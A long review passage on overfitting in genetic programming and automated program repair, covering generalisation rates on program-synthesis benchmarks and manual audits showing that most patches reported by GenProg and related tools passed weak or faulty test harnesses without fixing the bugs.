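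Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, reduce the outcome of such an experiment to one figure. The training success rate, s_training, is the percentage of runs that find a program passing every training case, meaning every fitness case used in the search. For the test success rate, s_test, they take the program from each run that did best on the training cases and calculate the percentage of these programs that pass every unseen case. The generalisation rate is

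G = s_test / s_training × 100

In the Grade problem, a program receives a student's score and four grade boundaries and must return a letter grade. With 25 training cases, 83 of 100 runs found a program that passed all of them, but only 4 found one that also passed the 1,000 unseen cases. G, the percentage of programs passing the training cases that also passed the unseen ones, is therefore 4/83 × 100, or 4.8, so about 95% of them had overfitted.

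Passing every unseen case is a strict requirement. A program that is wrong on 0.5% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 200 random training cases but only a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 random unseen ones. If it passed the training cases, it would almost certainly count as overfitted. With 100 unseen cases, its chance of passing them all would be 61%. This makes it hard to compare rates from experiments with different numbers of unseen cases.

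G also doesn't measure how many problems a method solves. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) tested six search methods on 200 list-processing tasks with 100 examples each, and checked every passing program on 100 unseen examples. Genetic programming found passing programs for 65 tasks, and 57 of those programs (88%) generalised. A random-sampling method had the highest rate, 96%, but it solved only 24 tasks, most of them easy. One version of Yuan and Banzhaf's own method had a slightly lower rate, 94%, but it solved 141 tasks, so it found 133 programs that generalised, compared with 23 for random sampling.

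Sobania and colleagues nevertheless consider G more important than raw success. The user of a method that rarely overfits can keep running it until it finds a program, but if the method often overfits, the user has to label many more cases by hand to tell whether a passing program works.

### From training scores to benchmark suites

Researchers in the early years of genetic programming seldom measured overfitting. Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2017) note in *Unsure When to Stop?* that most of the problems in John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, a founding text of the field, had no unseen data. For those problems, readers could see that an evolved program fit the given cases, but not whether it implemented the rule behind them.

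Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, gave the field a common set of 29 problems from introductory programming courses, now known as PSB1, with rules for building the training and test sets. Helmuth and Kelly added PSB2 in 2021, with 25 harder problems from coding competitions and courses. According to *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025), each PSB2 problem has one million random examples and a small set of edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list. The training set combines the edge cases with random examples, typically for a total of 200. The test set is a random sample of 2,000.

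This design lets the search learn from the awkward inputs, but it also means the test set mostly measures performance on ordinary ones. If the designers overlooked an edge case, a program could fail on it and still count as a success, because a random sample would rarely include it.

The benchmark suites didn't end the confusion between training and test success. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) surveys 54 papers and theses that used PSB1. Some did not say whether their success rates came from the training set or the test set, and some used only the training set. Sobania et al. include all of them and warn that the resulting averages may look better than they should.

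### Special cases, coincidences and surplus code

The crudest way for a program to pass its tests is to store the answers. Rosin (2019), in *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, observed this on the Collatz problem from PSB1 with hill climbing, a search that repeatedly changes a single program and keeps any change that doesn't lower its score. The task is to repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. Basic hill climbing collected rules of the form "if the input is X, output Y". Each rule raised the training score a little, but the score on unseen inputs stopped improving. The program could have at most 32 instructions, so the search ran out of room for more rules, and none of its 30 runs succeeded.

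Rosin's alternative, delayed acceptance, tries many candidates before accepting the best one. This favours large improvements, which a single stored answer can't provide. A typical run first found a loop that multiplied by 3 and divided by 4 while counting steps. This rule was wrong, but it gave fairly good answers on unseen numbers and had most of the parts of the correct rule. Delayed acceptance solved the problem in 18 of 30 runs, the first reported success on it.

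A program can also overfit without storing any answers. The Small or Large problem requires a program to return "small" if a number is below 1,000, "large" if it is 2,000 or more, and an empty string otherwise. A program that uses 990 as its lower boundary has the right structure, and it passes unless a training case falls between 990 and 999. With 25 training cases, Sobania and colleagues measured a G of 2 on this problem and 65 on Count Odds, where the program must count the odd numbers in a list. The difference is probably due in part to Small or Large having only three possible outputs, so that an incorrect program often returns the right answer by luck. On Count Odds, a program that tests for oddness incorrectly will soon miscount.

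Surplus code is another suspected cause of overfitting. Evolved programs often grow from generation to generation with little gain in fitness, which researchers call bloat. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, list five theories of why this happens. One is that inactive code protects a program during crossover, since swapping a piece that does nothing can't do any harm. Another is that long programs far outnumber short ones with the same behaviour, so a search that has stopped improving drifts towards the long ones.

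Bloat wastes computation, but it doesn't necessarily cause overfitting. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite work that found the two independent. Yuan and Banzhaf's results also show no simple link between them. On the list-processing tasks, simulated annealing produced the largest programs, averaging 22.5 parts, and had the lowest generalisation rate, 82%. But the method with the smallest programs, averaging 10.4 parts, had the second-lowest rate, 85%. The methods solved different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

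### Fitting noise in symbolic regression

Much of the older literature on overfitting concerns symbolic regression, which evolves a formula to fit measured data. The measurements contain errors, and an overfitted formula reproduces them along with the underlying trend. A good formula should therefore miss many training points slightly, and it can make sense to stop the search before the fit becomes too close.

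Gonçalves and colleagues tested rules for when to stop training, using three datasets of drug properties. One dataset had 131 examples with 626 input variables each, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns. One rule measures what share of the small changes that would improve the current model would also make its errors more even across the training data. In experiments that built neural networks, this share was usually above 90% for about the first 50 rounds on two of the datasets, but had dropped below 20% by round 100. When most of the improvements make the errors less even, Gonçalves and colleagues treat this as a sign that there is nothing more to learn from the data.

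Early stopping makes little sense for the problems in PSB1 and PSB2 because their training answers contain no errors. A program that fails even one training case is wrong, so the search has to continue until it finds one that passes them all. Overfitted programs here fail on inputs that the training cases don't represent, and remedies must either add information or improve the choice among programs that pass.

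### Simplification and the smallest passing program

In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) started with 899 evolved programs that passed all their training cases, covering 24 problems. The PushGP system had evolved them in Push, a language in which any sequence of instructions will run. Simplification deletes a few random pieces of a program, reruns the training cases, and keeps the shorter version if every result is unchanged. It repeats this 10,000 times. Helmuth and colleagues ran each of five variants of the procedure 100 times on every program.

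Simplification raised the share of programs that generalised from 65% to 76%. About a third of the attempts to simplify an overfitted program produced one that generalised, while just over 1% of the attempts on a program that already generalised produced one that did not. The five variants did about equally well.

Simplification can help because it removes code that has no effect on the training cases but does affect other inputs. Rewriting x + 0 as x could not help in this way, because it doesn't change the output for any input. But deletion can also remove code that is needed only for unseen inputs, as can happen when GenProg minimises a patch. This happened with one of the six programs for the Double Letters problem. With one of the variants, only 37 of 100 simplifications still generalised.

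The improvement from 65% to 76% is measured across all the programs, so it mostly reflects the easier problems. Two problems contributed 100 programs each, and several contributed fewer than five. Overfitted programs that shrank to fewer than about 25 parts were much more likely to generalise than those that stayed large. Helmuth and colleagues call this a correlation, "if not causation". Problem difficulty might explain some of it, since a hard problem may require a long program and also be easier to get wrong.

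A synthesiser that works from examples has to choose among several programs that fit them. Synthesisers commonly rank these programs by size, or by their probability under a model of typical code, and return the top one. Rosin's search ranks by size, with a bonus for instructions that do nothing and can be removed. Averaged over the 18 benchmarks it solved, 79.9% of the passing programs it accepted during its runs generalised, as did 84.3% of the final, simplified programs. Every final program that was as small as any the search found for its benchmark generalised.

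That 100% has two qualifications. First, the user must do many runs to learn the smallest size. Second, one of the 18 benchmarks was fast sorting, where the search trained on lists of up to 201 numbers and the test lists had up to 100,001. Several programs passed the training cases, but none sorted the long lists within the original time limit. The smallest program passed after Rosin relaxed the limit for the test.

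One reason to prefer small programs is that there are fewer of them, so the learning-theory bound requires fewer tests. With too few tests, though, this preference can favour a wrong program. For `larger`, deleting the faulty line gives a shorter program than adding the right condition, so the preference would select the deletion. Rosin's benchmarks had up to 200 training examples.

### Lexicase selection and resampled cases

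Genetic programming traditionally adds up a program's errors on the training cases and selects parents by the total. Lexicase selection uses the cases one at a time. To choose a parent, it shuffles the cases and keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then the programs among those with the lowest error on the second, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out. If several programs remain, it picks one at random. Helmuth (2015) explains that a program can therefore become a parent by doing well on a few cases, even if it does poorly on the others.

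The survey of PSB1 papers found that lexicase and its variants had the best average success rates, both in PushGP and in systems that evolve Python code. However, on some problems with few possible outputs, especially those with a yes/no answer, programs that pass the training cases often fail on unseen ones, and the generalisation rate is particularly low with lexicase. The survey suggests that using a total score limits overfitting because it hides which cases a program got right, which makes individual cases harder to exploit. It still recommends improving lexicase rather than abandoning it, because lexicase also finds the most programs that pass the unseen cases.

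Down-sampled lexicase uses a different random subset of the cases in each generation. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, used a quarter of the cases for 1,200 generations, which takes about as much computation as using all of them for 300. They cite earlier results in which standard lexicase solved 13 of the 25 PSB2 problems and the down-sampled version solved 17. We can't tell from these figures whether changing the subset discourages programs that depend on particular cases, as one might expect. A method can solve more problems simply because it examines more programs, and G can't be calculated without training success rates.

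### Metamorphic tests and counterexamples

Labelling 200 cases by hand is slow, and for a small function it may take longer than writing the code. Sobania and colleagues' system, MTGP, supplements the labelled cases with metamorphic tests, which check a relation between two outputs without requiring the correct output for either input. For Grade, the test runs a program on a random score and then on a higher one, and fails the program if the grade gets worse. For Count Odds, adding even numbers to the list must leave the count unchanged, and adding odd numbers must increase it.

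The experiments compared MTGP with standard genetic programming on three problems, with 100 runs for each setting. Both methods used lexicase selection. MTGP added metamorphic tests to the labelled cases to bring the total to 200, except in the last column of the table, where it had 200 labelled cases and 800 metamorphic tests. The figures in the table are generalisation rates.

| Problem | Method | 25 labelled | 50 labelled | 100 labelled | 200 labelled |
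|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | Standard | 65 | 78 | 91 | 98 |
| Count Odds | MTGP | 63 | 81 | 97 | 100 |
| Grade | Standard | 5 | 14 | 28 | 48 |
| Grade | MTGP | 19 | 20 | 39 | 62 |
| Small or Large | Standard | 2 | 14 | 38 | 48 |
| Small or Large | MTGP | 12 | 32 | 34 | 62 |

MTGP had the higher rate in seven of the nine comparisons with fewer than 200 labelled cases, and in all three with 200. Some of the differences come from very few programs. The rates of 2% and 12% for Small or Large, for instance, are 2 successes out of 94 and 7 out of 58.

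A higher G did not always mean more working programs. On Count Odds with 50 labelled cases, G rose from 78 to 81, but the number of runs that produced a program passing all the unseen cases fell from 46 to 35. MTGP counts a run as successful in training only if its program also passes the metamorphic tests, and fewer runs found such a program. The higher G may be worth the drop in successful runs to a user who can run the search again.

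Labelled cases also helped more than metamorphic tests. On Grade, standard genetic programming with 200 labelled cases reached a G of 48, while MTGP with 100 of each reached 39. This is partly because the metamorphic relations allow some incorrect programs. A program that gives every student an A passes all the metamorphic tests for Grade, because a higher score never leads to a worse grade. For Small or Large, the relation requires only that a bigger number never gets a "smaller" label, so it catches a program with erratic special cases but not one that wrongly sets its lower boundary at 990.

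Choosing each test case to expose a particular wrong program also makes it more useful. Counterexample-driven genetic programming, which Błądek, Krawiec and Swan published in 2018, does this using a formal specification supplied by the user. It works like the loop that Padhi and colleagues studied, except that evolution proposes the programs. A solver checks promising programs against the specification, and each counterexample becomes a new fitness case. A program that passes this check is correct for every input the specification covers, so overfitting can remain only where the specification is wrong or incomplete.

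An informal variant does not use the specification. It starts with a small sample of the user's training cases and adds others that the best current programs fail. This saves computation and focuses the search on the cases that matter, but the final check still uses only the user's finite set of cases, so a program that passes them all can overfit just as in ordinary genetic programming.

### Language models on the same benchmarks

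A language model can use a written description as well as examples, and the description may resolve ambiguities in the examples. The PSB2 problem Spin Words requires a program that reverses every word of five or more letters in a string. The example "helpful" → "lufpleh" fits that rule, but it also fits a program that reverses the whole string.

Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model far weaker than current ones, on 25 problems. They gave GPT-4o each problem's description, its examples or both, and made 100 attempts per problem with each method. An attempt succeeded if its program passed all the training cases and 2,000 unseen ones. The table shows how many problems each method solved at least once.

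| Method | 200 training cases | 50 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples only | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 18 |

PushGP solved three fewer problems when it had fewer examples, but the reduction made no difference to GPT-4o when it also had the description. With examples alone, GPT-4o did better on several problems when it had fewer of them. Its successes rose from 52 to 80 out of 100 on Spin Words, and from 9 to 34 on Middle Character, which asks for the middle one or two letters of a string. PushGP runs every candidate on the examples, so each extra example can eliminate wrong programs. GPT-4o wrote each program in one attempt, without running it, so extra examples only made the prompt longer. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that many examples may obscure the important ones. Their success measure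 combines training and test results, so it doesn't distinguish failed programs that overfitted from those that never passed the training cases.

PushGP and GPT-4o together solved 23 of the 25 problems, including five that only PushGP solved. This total pools their separate results and does not come from a combined search like AlphaEvolve.

Many of the problems come from public websites, so a language model may have seen their solutions. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) found signs of this in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Given only the opening words of one PSB2 problem, "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed a similar problem description and wrote a function for it. Copilot could do more than recall solutions, since it also correctly handled an altered version of another problem. But success on unseen cases is weaker evidence of generalisation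 for a language model than for PushGP, which builds its programs from random code.

Systems that let a language model run and debug its code again risk overfitting the examples. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that ranks and selects programs by their results on PSB2's training cases, and the paper measures success on the separate test set. The experiments also used HumanEval-X, a popular set of programming tasks for language models. It has no such held-out split, so a program that overfits the tests used to select it would count as a success.

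## Manual audits of patches reported as repairs

The PSB2 problems come with known right answers, but nobody has a comparable list for a web server or a language interpreter. To tell whether a patch fixes a bug in a large program, someone usually has to read the patch and work out what it does. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found no systematic check of this kind on GenProg's patches, although several papers had analysed the patches in other ways.

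### The claim of 55 repaired bugs

In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code. To avoid picking bugs that suited the tool, they searched each program's version history for points where it began to pass tests it had failed before, which normally means that a developer fixed something. The PHP interpreter supplied 44 of the bugs, and libtiff, an image-file library, supplied 24. GenProg could use each program's latest test suite, including tests the developers had added after the buggy version.

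Renting cloud computers for all 105 bugs cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug, rounded up to $8 in the paper's title. The paper's comparison was Tarsnap, a backup company that had paid outsiders about $17 for each non-trivial fix. According to Langdon's genetic programming bibliography, the paper won bronze at the 2012 Humies, a competition for evolutionary computing results that rival human work.

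### An audit of the published patches

GenProg's developers also published the patches and test scripts, and Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard, at MIT, checked the patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair searches at random instead of evolving its patches, and its developers had reported repairs for all 24 bugs they tried, which were among GenProg's 55. AE searches in a fixed order and tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tested. Its developers had reported repairs for 54 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for the patches from PAR, another prominent tool, but did not get them, so the audit covers only tools whose developers had shared their results.

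The auditors applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in its test suite and compared the output with the correct output. They then read in context every plausible patch, meaning one with which the program produced correct output on all of those inputs. For each patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that the patched program fails and the developers' version passes. For RSRepair, they examined only the first five patches for each bug.

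| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported as repaired | 55 of 105 | 24 of 24 | 54 of 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GenProg has more patches than bugs because Le Goues and colleagues ran it several times on each bug with different random choices.

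Anyone can check a verdict of "incorrect" by running the test that goes with it, which matters because two of the auditors, Long and Rinard, were developing rival repair tools, SPR and Prophet. A verdict of "correct" depends more on judgement, though all the patches that Qi and colleagues accepted behave the same way as the developers' fixes.

With two bugs fixed instead of 55, the $403 comes to about $200 per bug, not counting what it would cost to pay someone to find the five correct patches among the 414. The true cost per bug is probably higher, because a harness that accepts wrong patches saves computing time by ending runs early. A successful run took 96 minutes on average, and an unsuccessful one took 11.2 hours.

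### Two faults in the checking

Most of the drop from 55 bugs to 18 came from errors in how the harness and test scripts checked the patches. These errors affected PHP and libtiff, which account for all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches.

PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, so running it requires a PHP interpreter. GenProg's harness used the interpreter it had just patched instead of a standard copy, so a patch could interfere with the script testing it. The harness also discarded the lowest eight bits of the number Unix uses to report how a program ended. Those bits show whether a crash killed the program, and the next eight hold its exit code. The harness accepted a patch if the remaining bits were zero. A patch could therefore pass by crashing the interpreter, or by making the script finish with exit code 0 even though a test had failed. GenProg's developers had reported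 196 patches for 28 PHP bugs, but only 29 of those patches, for five bugs, were plausible.

Weimer had described part of this problem in the 2013 keynote. In some cases, PHP's test script and GenProg's harness read different bits, and GenProg's "fix" was to make PHP crash every time. Weimer did not say in the slides whether this affected the published count of 55.

The libtiff fault was simpler, since 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that libtiff's tools finished with exit code 0, not that the image they produced was correct. As Qi and colleagues understood it, libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. Of the 155 GenProg patches that passed them, 137 gave wrong output on at least one of the suite's own inputs.

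The two faults don't undermine the original claim equally. PHP's tests were good enough to reject the bad patches, but the harness misread the results. With libtiff, the harness correctly reported that the patches had passed the developers' tests, but those tests checked very little. If a plausible patch is one that passes the tests as written, the libtiff patches were plausible. Qi and colleagues used a stricter standard that requires correct output on every test input.

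The count of plausible patches depends heavily on the standard used. Of the 37 bugs that GenProg lost at this stage, 23 were in PHP and 14 were in libtiff. Accepting the libtiff scripts as they stand would raise the number of bugs with plausible GenProg patches from 18 to 32, but the number with a correct patch would still be two.

### Patches that delete functionality

Qi and colleagues read the plausible patches and found that most, though some looked complicated, had the same effect as a single deletion. By their count, this was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. A single deletion here means removing one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it.

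This usually happened when the failing test was the only one that used the faulty feature. Removing the feature, or the part the test reached, made the failure disappear without breaking any other test. Researchers had asked in earlier papers why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when the developers had needed complex ones. Qi and colleagues answered that the bugs required complex patches and that GenProg's simple ones had not fixed them.

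One of the libtiff bugs was a faulty check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too big for the space that holds it. The test suite included a valid input that the check wrongly rejected, but no bad input that it needed to reject. GenProg's patches removed the check, which brought back a known security hole from an earlier version of libtiff. A remote attacker could use the hole to run any code they chose.

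Other patches broke everyday functions, such as decompressing ordinary files or setting an array element to an integer. These patches were for bugs in PHP, gzip and the lighttpd web server, where the test suites covered the failing case but not ordinary use of the same feature.

Some of the deletions were less harmful. Two fixed memory errors by removing the code that frees memory. The program then gradually uses more memory than it needs, but it may never run out, and human developers sometimes do the same thing when a memory bug is hard to trace. Another let lighttpd start even if its configuration file contained an unrecognised setting. These patches are still incorrect, but an administrator who urgently needs a working server might prefer them to the bug.

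Qi and colleagues point out that a test suite can be adequate for human developers but too weak for a repair tool. Developers know what the program is for and want it to work, so they would not normally delete a feature to satisfy a test.

### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

If nearly all the plausible patches are deletions, a tool that only makes deletions should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built Kali to test this. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug and takes the top 500. It first tries forcing each `if` condition to be always true or always false, then inserting an early `return`, and finally removing statements. It accepts a patch if the patched program gives correct output on every input in the suite.

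Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. Kali's patches were correct for three bugs, GenProg's for two and AE's for three. Deleting code can be a correct fix if the bug is code that shouldn't be there. The developers also fixed one of the Python bugs, for instance, by removing an `if` statement.

Kali had at most 1,700 patches to try for each of these bugs, while the other tools appear to have had tens of thousands. It searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed someone to name the source file to change. Kali usually found a patch within tens of minutes.

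When Qi and colleagues later re-ran GenProg with the harness faults corrected, it found no plausible patches for any of the 37 bugs removed from its total. The re-run made the comparison with Kali fairer, because Kali had also used a corrected harness. GenProg stops at the first patch that passes, so in the original runs the faulty harness could have stopped it before it reached a plausible one.

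Qi et al. (2015) suggest using patches from Kali, which only removes functionality, as clues to a bug's cause rather than as fixes. If removing code makes a failing test pass, that code probably has something to do with the failure. Of Kali's 24 plausible but incorrect patches, 13 changed a line that the developers had also changed, and five changed the same function. Another five changed a different function that was connected to the developers' fix, and one gave no useful clue. Kali can also help check a test suite, because an incorrect patch that passes reveals something the suite fails to test.

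### What happened with better tests

The case reports suggested that more tests lead to good repairs, as adding a sixth test did for nullhttpd. Qi and colleagues tested this idea on every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch. They corrected the PHP harness and made the 73 libtiff scripts compare the image, or data describing it, with the correct result. They also added tests that exposed the plausible but incorrect patches they had found. Then they repeated each run with the same random seed.

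GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs. All 13 were plausible but incorrect. Qi and colleagues wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

They offer two explanations. GenProg may be unable to build the right patches, since it can only delete statements or copy existing ones. SPR, with its richer set of edits, can build correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg can build only three of those patches. Alternatively, GenProg may be able to build correct patches but search too inefficiently to find them. Its fitness score gives the search little guidance, and RSRepair's developers had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg did.

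The restricted set of edits probably explains more of the result. GenProg had already found correct patches for two bugs, so if it could build them for only about three, a better search could have fixed only about one more. However, the figure of three includes only patches that SPR can also build, and GenProg may be able to build others.

This also helps explain the different result for nullhttpd, which already contained code that GenProg could reuse for the fix. An extra test can reject a bad patch, but it leads to a good one only if the tool can build one and find it in time. In terms of Weimer's formula, the limit was now GenProg's technique, not the test suite. The tests were still worth adding, because no patch is better than one that reopens a security hole.

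Qi and colleagues also examined ClearView, a tool that uses more than tests. It monitors a program during normal use and learns conditions that always hold, such as the range of a value. When an attack violates one of these conditions, ClearView patches the running program to deal with the violation. In an earlier evaluation, a hostile team attacked ten security holes in the Firefox browser. ClearView's patches closed nine, and Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct. ClearView is only meant to keep a program running safely, and it handles a narrow class of bugs, so its success rate isn't comparable with GenProg's.

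### The response from the benchmark's developers

Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues expanded the 105 bugs into ManyBugs, a benchmark of 185 bugs in nine C programs, and set stricter rules for it in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015). They ran the tests at least 100 times to make sure the results didn't vary, and excluded any test that a plainly broken program could pass, such as a program that crashes on startup.

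These rules did not remove all the problems. Qi and colleagues checked a version of ManyBugs shortly before their paper came out. The harness no longer counted PHP crashes as passes, but it still used the patched interpreter to run the tests, and the libtiff scripts still checked only for exit code 0. That check detects crashes but may pass a program that quits immediately without an error.

Le Goues and colleagues kept PHP's own testing framework to stay close to what its developers had intended, and worked around its limitations as best they could. In their baseline results, GenProg "repaired" 90 of the 185 bugs, including 17 of the 24 in libtiff. They did not check these patches for correctness, and they warn that passing tests does not fully establish the quality of a repair. The baseline therefore counts patches that passed the test harness. They also report that libtiff's suite runs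 only 25% of the statements in the modules that contain the bugs, so a tool could delete much of the code in those modules without causing a test to fail.

The benchmark's developers accept on its website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, that some of the test suites, libtiff's in particular, are too weak to support strong claims about correctness. They thank Qi and colleagues and point readers to their alternative harnesses. In 2017, four of the developers published a note on the issues Qi and colleagues had raised, with results from other harnesses.

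They also defend their use of the original developers' tests, saying that they lacked the knowledge to reconstruct exactly what those developers had wanted. The extra checks in the alternative harnesses depend on Qi and colleagues' own ideas about what the programs should do. This defence is reasonable for the libtiff results, since in practice a repair tool has only the project's existing tests. It doesn't help with the PHP patches that failed the developers' tests and were counted as passing only because the harness misread the result.

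### A second audit, on Java programs

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, by Martinez and colleagues, tests whether the problem is limited to GenProg, or to old C programs with poor tests. They used 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of 357 real bugs from five Java projects. The 224 bugs come from the four projects with conventional test suites, which together have 12,182 tests for 231,000 lines of code.

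They ran three tools they had written themselves. Two, jGenProg and jKali, were Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The third, Nopol, is a semantics-based tool that changes an `if` condition or adds a new one. Each attempt could last up to three hours and stopped at the first patch that passed the tests.

The tools found 84 plausible patches for 47 bugs. One author judged each patch and then reviewed the verdict with another. They called a patch correct if it was identical or equivalent to the developers' fix, and "unknown" if they disagreed or had doubts. The audit took more than ten full days.

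| Tool | Plausible patches | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

The 11 correct patches fixed nine different bugs, or 4% of the 224. jGenProg correctly fixed 2.2% of the bugs, close to the 1.9% that Qi and colleagues found for GenProg on the C programs. Modern Java test suites therefore did not prevent overfitting, and neither did Nopol's different method of building patches.

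One incorrect patch is for a method that should return an array of random samples. The method crashed when it tried to store a certain kind of object in the array. The developers fixed this by changing the array's type. jKali instead deleted the line that stores the samples, so the method returns an array with no samples in it. The patch still passes the only test for the bug, because that test checks that the array has a length of one, and deleting the line doesn't change the length.

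Other patches relied on details of the test data. For example, if the failing test used a 2 × 2 matrix, a tool might add a condition that makes the patch work only for matrices of that size. The patch for `larger` that checks whether `b` is 7 has the same flaw.

Martinez and colleagues call a bug under-specified if its tests are so weak that a tool can make them pass just by removing code. They list 21 such bugs, which are all the bugs jKali patched except one where the deletion was correct. Nopol found a correct patch for one of the 21, so a tool can return a correct patch even when the tests are weak enough to accept a wrong one.

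Stopping at the first patch limits what this audit can show about the tools, since a correct patch might have come later. jGenProg's random choices probably mattered less. When Martinez and colleagues ran it ten times on each of the 27 bugs it had patched, it found a plausible patch every time for 18 of them. It found no patches in ten runs on each of five bugs it had not patched.

### How much depends on the judge

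Martinez and colleagues attribute the gap between 55 and 2 partly to under-specified bugs and partly to possible subjectivity in judging correctness. If the tests leave a program's intended behavior unclear, the person judging the patch has to decide what the program should do.

Qi and colleagues accept that correctness can be hard to judge or even define, but argue that it was clear for every patch they audited. Their tests support this for the incorrect patches. Subjectivity also cannot explain most of the gap. The 23 PHP bugs dropped out because their patches failed existing tests, so only the 14 libtiff bugs and the 16 bugs with plausible but incorrect patches could be disputed. Even then, many of those 16 are fairly clear, since few people would call removing an overflow check a repair.

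Deciding what counts as a bug may leave more room for disagreement. Qi and colleagues concluded from the programs' change logs that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in what the program does, so the older version had nothing wrong with it. For ManyBugs, Le Goues and colleagues labelled only 12 of 185 as feature additions, although their category may be narrower. A repair tool can hardly guess a new feature from one failing test, which is a reason to leave out those 36 cases. Doing so would raise GenProg's success rate only slightly, to 3% if both of its correct patches were among the remaining 69.

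One bug in the Java audit shows why judging a patch can take hours. Stopping a timer that was already paused overwrote its saved stop time. The developers added a condition to set the stop time only if the timer is running. Nopol's condition instead compares the stop time with an unrelated constant that happens to equal 1. Nopol's patch is correct, although it looks like a typical overfitted one. The stop time is −1 while the timer is running and a large number of milliseconds when it is paused, so the two conditions always agree.

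A hurried reader could easily have rejected that patch, or accepted a wrong one that looked sensible. The two authors discussed each verdict together, so Martinez and colleagues could not measure how often independent judges would agree, but they published their patches and explanations so that others could check them. The correctness of 12 patches is unknown, so the share of correct ones could be anywhere from 13% to 27%, if the other verdicts are right.

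## Controlled experiments with held-out tests and formal specifications

In a controlled experiment, researchers can vary the strength of the test suite and how faulty the program is, one at a time, and judge every patch with held-out tests. This can show whether a stronger suite or a less faulty program leads to better patches. A manual audit can't show this because it examines patches for existing bugs without changing the programs or their tests. The experiment requires many faulty programs, each with two thorough test suites. Large software projects rarely have a second suite, but researchers can build one for a homework assignment.

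### The IntroClass experiment

Smith and colleagues collected the homework of about 200 students in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments included finding the median of three numbers, finding the smallest of four, and turning a score into a grade. The instructor's own solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked to an automatic grader, which showed how many tests they had passed but not the tests themselves. The 998 different faulty versions they submitted make up the IntroClass benchmark.

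Each assignment has two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the requirements by dividing the possible inputs into groups and testing one input from each. Smith and colleagues generated the other with KLEE, a tool that finds inputs to exercise each branch of a program. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand for any branches it missed.

The main experiment used the instructor's tests for repair and held out the generated ones. It covered the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. For each version, Smith and colleagues made training suites with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of those tests, keeping the ratio of passes to failures the same. They ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) 20 times each on every suite with different random seeds, for 62,240 attempts per tool (778 × 4 × 20). They ran AE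 only once per bug because it makes no random choices.

| Tool | Faulty programs patched | Held-out tests passed, median patch | Held-out tests passed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The last two columns give shares of tests, not patches. A median of 75% means that at least half of the patches passed no more than 75% of the held-out tests, and so failed at least one. It doesn't show how many patches were correct, since in principle every patch could pass most of the tests and still fail one.

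GenProg and TrpAutoRepair build patches from code already in the program, so such short programs might have put them at a disadvantage. But giving them more code to copy from did not increase the number of patches or reduce overfitting.

### Factors that affected patch quality

Patches built with more of the instructor's tests passed more of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues call the share of the suite that the tool received "coverage", which is different from code coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, but none of the factors they tested by regression, including this one, explained much of the variation between patches.

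The quality of the original program also mattered. When the program was nearly correct, TrpAutoRepair tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed. This is partly because a program that already passes 90% of its tests has few left to fix and many that a patch could break. GenProg showed a slight opposite trend. On average, its patches did net harm to programs that had passed less than 75% of their training tests and made almost no difference to the rest. Smith and colleagues conclude that both tools do more good than harm to programs that fail many tests, but GenProg's trend doesn't support this.

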